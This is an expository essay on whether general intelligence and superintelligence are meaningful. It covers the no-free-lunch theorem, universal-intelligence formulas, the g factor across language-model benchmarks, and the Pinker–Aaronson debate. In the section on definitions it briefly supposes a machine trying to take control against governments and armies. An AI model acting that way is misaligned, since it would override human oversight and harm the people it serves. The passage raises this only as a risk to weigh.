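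It is harder to say what justifies that preference. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the theorem applies even to evidence that the preference has worked in the past, since each past problem is only one more observation. They imagine creatures that each follow some rule for turning one number from 0 to 18 into another, and that survive a day only if they answer correctly. After three days, every survivor has given three right answers. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth answer right, which is no better than chance. Evolution can't produce good learners unless simple rules are more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think they are, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines.

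This is a serious problem for philosophers, but it applies equally to people and machines. If people can rely on the world being orderly, computers can too.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, wrote in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

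Yudkowsky's main point was that we don't live in a world where every sequence of events is equally likely. He illustrated it with a rule from the eighteenth century, now named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, and with no other information about the coin,

$$P(\text{next toss is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 for another head. The rule adjusts to any bias as the tosses accumulate, but it ignores their order, so it misses patterns that a person would spot. The table shows how often three ways of guessing would be right in the long run. The second always picks the side that is more likely according to Laplace's rule.

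| Coin | Always guess heads | Laplace's rule | Person looking for patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Repeats heads, tails, tails | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Fair | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, each method does at least as well as the one to its left. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in any world like ours. He puts Solomonoff induction at the most general end. This ideal method, which no real computer could run, considers every computer program that could be producing the tosses and gives more weight to shorter ones.

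The theorem still holds, because other coins would reverse the order. A coin could repeat heads, tails, tails until the person noticed, and from then on land the opposite way from what the person expected. Ordinary coins don't behave like this, but opponents sometimes do. The amateur who kept beating the Go program KataGo exploited its habits in much the same way. The theorem is therefore a little more relevant to war and business than to weather or chemistry.

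If Chollet's argument showed that machines could not have more general ability than people, it would also show that people could not have more than octopuses. Averaged over all possible worlds, a person predicts no better than an octopus or someone tossing a coin.

Yudkowsky's example of human generality is that people can work on the Moon, for which natural selection never prepared them, while octopuses can't. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes. He agreed that humans are not absolutely general, because they rely on the past being a guide to the future, but it is as good a guide on the Moon as on Earth. But reaching the Moon took hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of science, so it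 is better evidence that human civilisation is general than that a single brain is.

### Specialists and generalists

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem counts worlds that will never exist, so he relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, engineering and intelligence, under which getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. In an essay first published in 2017 and later updated on The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter than every living species in that species' own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, he writes, but nobody could build it. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence, and that specialists would outcompete even a moderately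 good generalist.

Such trade-offs are real, but they apply to minds with the same resources. Suppose that skill at a task equals the computing power devoted to it. A specialist with 10 units has a skill of 10. A generalist that divides 1,000 units equally among 50 tasks has a skill of 20 at each, so it beats a 10-unit specialist at every task. It would lose to a specialist that also had 1,000 units, but people can't enlarge their brains to keep up. The decision premise compares machines with people, and a machine that loses to specialised machines may still make better decisions than any person.

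One of Hoel's readers similarly commented that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so the theorem clearly doesn't prevent one mind from being much more capable than another in practice. There may be a limit beyond which every improvement makes a mind worse at something else, but humans could be a long way below it. The reader added that software can reorganise itself for each task, while an animal is stuck with its body.

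Learning some tasks also helps with others. A program that learns to read can use the same skill for law, medicine and history. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, have diagnosed patients, forecast elections and run a simulated vending machine. Hoel acknowledged part of this in a later note, writing that single systems could now do very well at several tasks and that he expected AI about as general as humans in his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

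### A score for all environments

Pinker complained in 2022 that no logician had ever worked out what general intelligence would ideally consist of. Two computer scientists had tried fifteen years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is close to Pinker's own definition except that it covers many goals and environments at once. They then turned it into a formula:

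$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and *Υ* (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give a total reward of at most 1. *μ* is one of these environments, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The rewards in each environment define the agent's goal there. *K* is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across all the environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

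Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next, and a person who answered 58 would lose a mark.

The weights make narrow experts score badly. If a simple game takes 10 bits to describe and a more complicated one takes 20, a perfect result at the complicated game adds about a thousandth as much to the score. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a basic learner that records what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the learner repeats whatever action has brought the best reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it gets the higher score because it can pick up simple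 patterns in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue can do nothing.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a version that could serve as a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects basing the formula on a preference for simple environments.

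A worse problem is that complexity depends on the programming language, just as one English word may take a whole sentence to translate. The theoretical computer that fixes the language is called the reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of this machine can completely change the ranking. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move earns the full reward and going right means never earning any. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere.

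Hutter had earlier designed an ideal agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They regarded the machines in their examples as unnatural, but knew of no good way to define which machines are natural.

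They also proved that no agent dominates any other over all the environments a computer could simulate, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Dominance is possible only over a smaller set of environments, such as those people care about.

In the newest answer, Ebtekar, Hutter and colleagues measure complexity relative to the information a predictor already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to reproduce it. They prove that an ideal predictor with access to all existing information can do substantially worse than a rival only if the rival's program contains extra information about the answers, such as next year's sports results. Their proof is about prediction, so it doesn't address Leike and Hutter's examples, which are about action. An agent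 that strongly believes a move will be disastrous may never try it, and so never find out that the belief was wrong.

A single correct score for general intelligence therefore seems unattainable. But Leike and Hutter's results depend on giving enormous weight to environments that almost nobody would choose as a test, and are no reason to doubt that people are more generally capable than Deep Blue.

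### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether humans have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. LeCun, a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks who was then leaving his job as a senior AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that the concept made no sense. He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said humans "suck" at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

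Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk wrote that Hassabis was right.

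LeCun and three colleagues responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither. Even if a brain could compute anything given unlimited time and memory, real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

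Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much. An old home computer can also run any program if it has enough time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is stronger, since it concerns what people have done with limited brains. Counting the problems people can't solve doesn't rebut it. Almost all possible problems, like most of the 15 quintillion rules that turn 0 into 7, have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them.

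LeCun and Russell disagree more about the word "general" than about machines. LeCun describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which is very close to what Russell means by making good decisions. If humans are as bad at chess as LeCun says, they may be just as bad at other tasks that no machine yet does better.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

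Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define SAI in two ways. In their summary, it is intelligence that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. Later in the paper, it is intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, important or not, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They propose to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

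Their case for specialisation combines the no-free-lunch theorem with an argument about resources. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. They point to AlphaFold, which transformed protein structure prediction by concentrating on that problem, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants the best possible protein predictor. But people do a finite number of jobs, and nobody needs a machine that can do infinitely many things.

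The premise about decisions still holds under the new name. Running companies, commanding armies and governing countries are all important things that people do, so a system that met either definition of SAI could learn to do each of them better than people. Doing them well consists largely of making good decisions. Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI may be achievable and recommend it as the goal of the whole field, which implies that the field should work towards machines that make better decisions than people.

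They might reply that this would take many specialised systems instead of one, but that matters less than it seems, for two reasons. First, some specialities are very broad. Chess requires no outside knowledge, but specialising in war would require an understanding of weather, supply lines, politics and what frightened people do. Second, Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system can match the specialists by sending each problem to a specialised part of itself.

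The emphasis on learning may even strengthen the risk argument. Engineers can test a system's current abilities, but a system that quickly learns to do anything important might have new ones next month that nobody has tested.

SAI has the same weighting problem, since one system may learn languages faster and another may learn engineering faster. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task important or useful, and say that their argument doesn't depend on it. That may be true for building machines, but which tasks are important or useful matters most when judging whether such machines would be good for people.

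### What current definitions require

Goldfeder and colleagues don't think humans are general, so they reject most definitions of AGI for referring to humans. But a definition can be useful even if the term it defines is badly chosen. The more practical differences between definitions are whom the machine has to beat, at what, and by how much.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test machines on a standard list of mental abilities, using the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent is AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems tested in 2025 fell short of AGI because their abilities were uneven. They did very well where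 knowledge mattered but had serious weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. The same paper notes that the definition doesn't cover acting independently and leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025, sets a much higher standard. Its accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and public figures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

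Company leaders use definitions that fall between these two or come close to the second. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can also use the internet, order materials and direct experiments. OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, writes that people often think of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond it.

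| Definition | Compared with | At what | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | The full range of tested mental abilities | At least as well |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Better |
| AGI, Hassabis | Humans, including the most creative | All cognitive abilities | As well |
| Amodei's description | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Better |
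| SAI, Goldfeder and colleagues | Humans | Anything important, or any human task, after learning it | Better |
| Superintelligence, *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better |

A machine could meet the first definition without making better decisions than the people who now make important ones, since most well-educated adults would be poor generals. It could also fail the first definition and still be a better general than anyone alive. Poor long-term memory, for instance, might not matter much if the machine kept good records and consulted them.

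The statement's definition implies that the AI would make better decisions than people, because making decisions is a cognitive task. But "all humans" could mean every individual human or all of humanity working together. Kahn reports that Sam Altman uses the second meaning, AI smarter than all humans combined. The difference matters for the risk argument because a machine that tried to take control would face whole governments and armies.

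## What test scores show about one ability or many

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean g, the factor that captures how far people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, rather than the ability to reach many kinds of goals. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. If the abilities of AI systems also rise and fall together, we could learn a lot about what a system can do from a single number, even though intelligence has many dimensions.

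### How to find a common factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

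To summarise many tests in one number, a researcher first rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance. Statisticians call the result the first principal component. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the best weights are equal, and the component accounts for this share of all the variance:

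$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

| Correlation between tests | Share with 4 tests | Share with 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% |

A common factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's scores. Those figures come mostly from factor analysis, a related method that excludes whatever is specific to each test and so tends to give a lower share. The table also shows why a high share on a handful of tests is less impressive than it sounds, since even four unrelated tests would give 25 percent.

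None of this arithmetic explains why the scores go together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity in the mind that would produce it. The pattern is well established. Different sets of tests give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g helps predict how people do at school and at work.

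Scores on different tests could correlate without any general capacity. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. Suppose a mind has 100 of them, all independent and equally important, and each test uses 50 chosen at random. Two tests will then share about 25 abilities, half of those each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, roughly the figure found in people. Another theory is that abilities start out separate and help each other grow.

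A strong common factor also says nothing about how able anybody is. Researchers have found one in dogs, orangutans and deer.

### Constantin's question to Pinker

Pinker has long defended g as a measure of differences between people. In 2022, Aaronson passed on an objection to Pinker from his friend Sarah Constantin. If g accounts for much of the variation on nearly every intelligence test, and even correlates with the thickness of the brain's cortex, it may measure something real. Constantin asked why it should then stop making sense just above the highest level yet seen in a human.

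Pinker answered that g was "completely irrelevant" to AI, because it measures differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better suspension and sound system too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work. The better swimmers in a pentathlon may also be better fencers and shooters on average. Pinker thought that extending such scores to imagine a "supervehicle" or a "superathlete" was a fantasy that didn't help anyone build anything.

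Pinker's car comparison is useful because it is easy to guess why the scores go together. Manufacturers spend more on every part of an expensive car. Fitting a bigger engine to a cheap car would not improve its radio. But a manufacturer can also spend more on everything at once, and the magazine would be right to rate the resulting car higher than any before it. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against using g to explain ability than against using it to rank things.

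He also argued that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ, we would have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old AI programs could beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary, analogies and pattern puzzles, but none of these programs could drive a car or cure cancer.

This is a good reason not to interpret a machine's IQ score as we would a person's, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against. We can infer something about a person's reasoning from their memory for digits only because the two are correlated in people, and that correlation doesn't hold in a program written to store digits. Aaronson replied that he had meant understanding and insight, never memory or speed of calculation.

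Pinker's examples do not show whether modern AI systems resemble those programs. Nobody builds a language model for just one test. Researchers have given the same tests to thousands of models, so they can check whether models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others.

### Common factors in language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected language models' results on 12 tests from a public website. They removed models that looked like near-copies of others, which left 591. The tests covered school mathematics, medicine, law and history, among other subjects. In one test, models had to identify the most likely continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away.

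All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, well above the usual figure for humans. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on the factor, but the gains slowed after about 10 billion parameters. Half the models had fewer than about 7 billion, so the study mostly covered small models.

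Ilić and Gignac looked for reasons the correlations were so high. Many of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and models do not get tired. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also left out spatial ability, which human intelligence tests usually include. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of human intelligence tests, correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average. Ilić and Gignac wrote of "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because the models might simply have learned a great deal.

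Two newer studies found even larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found one factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026). Krakauer analysed 19 major models on five tests and then compared models released in different periods on four of those tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
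| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92 to 64 percent to companies' growing specialisation and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved most at hard mathematics and science. But the 64 percent is based on four models, too few for any statistical test. Four tests would also give about the same figure if their correlations were 0.5, as they are in people. So even if the fall is real, it would mean only that AI systems' abilities had become about as uneven as people's.

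Krakauer has somewhat better evidence from five tests, on which the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Part of this fall may be because the first of those periods was about twice as long, so its models probably differed more in overall quality. Scores on some older tests were also approaching the maximum, which leaves mainly small, accidental differences between models. Krakauer found no statistically reliable second factor in any period.

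Krakauer also removed the common factor, and seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others. But subtracting a model's overall level from its scores produces much of this pattern automatically, because scores above that level must be balanced by scores below it. With five equally correlated tests, the remaining correlations would average −0.25 even if no ability harmed another, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. More interestingly, competition mathematics remained positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

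### Why the scores rise together

In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Release dates can create a similar correlation between AI test scores. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of general progress up to its release date and luck that is independent for each test. If the variance of progress is three times the variance of luck, scores on any two tests will have a correlation of 0.75 across all models, but zero among models released on the same day.

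Krakauer checked for this by subtracting the trend over time from each test's scores. The common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time explains some of the pattern but far from all of it. The research group Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.73 between the tests it tracks, and warns that scores tend to correlate more strongly when tests cover models from many years.

Model size also accounts for part of the correlation between test scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 kinds of reasoning task, which fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. The factor may still reflect a real general ability. If larger models do better because they have more of that ability, then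 removing the effect of size also removes the effect of the ability.

The number of factors also depends on the method. Kearns's standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors explained. When Kearns allowed for the way scores level off near 0 and 100 percent, the analysis gave two large factors, with about 41 and 37 percent, whether or not it included model size. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that an earlier study of language models, by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests.

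Many of the models are also closely related. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,272 models on an exam covering 56 subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 between scores in different subjects. But about 98 percent of the models were variants that outside developers had made from a fairly small number of originals, so the sample contained far fewer independent models than its size suggests. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same internet text, so a model that has absorbed more of it will know more law and more medicine, whether or not it reasons better.

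Companies also know which tests people will judge them by. A company that prepares its model for all the popular tests will raise those scores together, and the common factor will partly measure preparation. Some models' training data included the test questions. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed the scores a great deal.

Finally, these studies miss abilities that no model has. If every model scores zero on a test, its scores cannot correlate with scores on other tests, and researchers drop it or never include it.

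Haznitrama and colleagues found a partial example when they gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on patients. Scores on one test, a set of pattern puzzles in pictures, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' general performance. In another, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The 11 people who tried this sometimes forgot where they had looked, but were nearly perfect when they had a record of their moves. The models had this record from the start, yet several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Newer models may well do better, but in July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, an ability that most tests do not measure.

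### One index for AI systems

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index puts the common factor to practical use by combining dozens of tests into one score. In simplified form, a model with capability *C* should get this fraction of the marks on a test of difficulty *D*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *a* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the marks. If *a* is 0.2, a model 10 points above that difficulty gets 88 percent and one 20 points above it gets 98 percent. Because tests of different difficulty overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have few tests in common.

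The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this and compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index can therefore support the claim that one model is more capable than another, at least on tests of this kind, but not that it is twice as capable. It can also give a low score to a model that excels at one speciality.

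In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance in this larger and more varied set of tests. The second component, which captured part of the remainder, was only on the edge of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

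Later results fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had long been better at programming and worse at mathematics than their general scores suggested. The gap in mathematics seemed to be closing and was under one point for two recent models.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single ability lies behind performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, as in Pinker's car comparison, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce much the same test scores.

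Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the money that companies spend on specialised training data, though it notes that such training might still help with other tasks. Aaronson offered a historical example on the other side. A nineteenth-century sceptic could reasonably have doubted that one device would ever play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums, since these abilities have little in common, but one general-purpose machine now does them all.

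In a deep world, progress on tests that companies can easily score would carry over to foreign policy and other areas with few clear results to learn from. In a contingent world, someone would have to find a way to train AI for those areas separately. AI could still become better than people at nearly everything, but it would take more work and money, and progress would probably be slowest where good training data are scarce.

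### Performance and competence

In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) says that when we see a person do one thing well, we infer a much wider competence. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions, for example, we assume that he can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Brooks thinks people go wrong when they make the same inference about machines.

His example was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The labelling programs of 2017 could answer none of these questions. Today's leading models can answer all of them, but only because their developers trained them on far more than labels, so inferring such knowledge from a correct label is no safer than it was in 2017.

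The g factor helps explain why inferring one ability from another works for people. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, people who are two standard deviations above average on one (about the top 2 percent) will on average be one standard deviation above average on the other, which is better than about 84 percent of people. The inference is far from certain, but it is much better than a guess.

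It also works fairly well from one language model to another. Given Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73, we would expect a model in the top 2 percent on one test to beat about 93 percent of the other models on a second test. Brooks's warning therefore applies less to comparisons among language models than it did to the separate programs of 2017. It still applies to comparisons between a model and a person, because a common factor among models measures only how models compare with one another.

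### Comparing models with people

Suppose we give visual puzzles and a science exam to three people and to three generations of an AI model. The scores are invented.

| | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 50 |
| Second model | 35 | 58 |
| Third model | 50 | 66 |
| Beginner | 70 | 20 |
| Student | 80 | 40 |
| Expert | 90 | 60 |

The science and puzzle scores have a correlation of 1 among the models and also among the people, so each group has a perfect common factor. But across all six models and people, the correlation is −0.25. The third model is clearly more capable than the first, and the expert is clearly more capable than the beginner, yet the third model beats the expert at science and loses to the beginner at puzzles. A single scale could therefore rank the members of either group perfectly and still be useless for comparing models with people.

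Real models and people differ in a similar way. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether ten models and people found the same versions of a test difficult. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The other eight showed little agreement or even tended to do relatively better where people did worse. Test conditions can also favour one side. Krakauer points out that testing a model without its usual tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down.

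The correlations among models weaken Kelly's case against dominance, because dominance is much less rare when abilities rise together. But the person's starting lead on each ability still matters. In the table, the third model has passed the expert at science. If each new generation gains 15 more points on the puzzles, the expert will stay ahead on them until the sixth model, even though the models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated.

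## Whether minds far beyond the human level are possible

AI models have improved quickly, but we can't tell from their test scores whether they will level off near the best people or go far beyond them. Pinker and Aaronson debated this on Aaronson's blog in the summer of 2022, starting with whether the word "superintelligence" describes anything.

Pinker thought most descriptions of a generally intelligent machine were either circular or mystical. Calling it "smarter than humans in every way" is circular because that doesn't explain what "smarter" means. The mystical ones give the machine a clairvoyant power to solve any problem. Pinker wrote that no physical system could have this power because none knows all the laws of its world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap".

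### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence either, so he gave the example of an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but think a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have done as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak.

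1. Thinking is a kind of computation that the brain carries out.
2. A computer could therefore, in principle, simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.
3. The simulation could run a thousand times faster than the brain.
4. Enough minds like this would outthink everyone else, and nearly everybody would call them superintelligent.
5. So superintelligence could exist, and whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

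The argument's first step is the computational theory of mind, which Pinker has championed throughout his career, so he could hardly object to it. The argument only requires that a simulation of Einstein's brain be possible, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how his brain was wired. Aaronson expected real AI to differ from the brain wherever that was convenient, as aeroplanes differ from birds.

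In the fourth step, Aaronson added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all working with thousands of copies of themselves. People would have little to do except understand and carry out these minds' ideas. He accepted that someone could agree with all this and still think such minds were thousands of years away.

Pinker objected that AI wasn't heading towards an artificial Einstein. Einstein pictured physical situations and worked with equations, whereas a neural network of the time would have had to learn patterns from billions of solved physics problems. That difference makes an artificial Einstein less likely, but Aaronson had offered the example only to show that superintelligence was possible.

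He also doubted that a faster Einstein would be superintelligent, because "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to a world government. Thinking faster would only have brought them to these conclusions sooner.

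One of Aaronson's readers replied that a superintelligence needn't be good at everything, and that discovering relativity in a couple of hours would be enough. But the premise that AI will make better decisions than people also covers governing countries and fighting wars. A machine with Einstein's gift for physics and Einstein's political judgement would not make better decisions than people in those areas.

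### Two meanings of "coherent"

In July, in the second round of the debate on Aaronson's blog, Pinker compared superintelligence to superpowers. He argued that being able to define "superpower" as a combination of flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and to recognise Superman on meeting him, doesn't show that a single kind of body could have all these abilities. Steroids increase strength and speed, but no dose will turn an athlete into Superman. Engineers used separate technologies to build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, and the idea of a "superpower" would have been useless to them. Pinker thought that people who talk about superintelligence treat many separate mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, as one quantity and then imagine far more of it.

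Pinker now explained that when he called superintelligence incoherent, he meant that it wasn't coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable", not that the word was meaningless. People can also define "miracle" and "perpetual motion machine", he wrote, and might even recognise one, but neither is coherent in that sense. This surprised Aaronson, who used "coherent" to mean roughly "we could recognize it if we saw it" and had thought Pinker was denying that we could.

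| | Could we recognise it? (Aaronson's sense) | Could it exist? (Pinker's sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | Yes | Yes |
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | No |
| Square circle | No | No |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Disputed |

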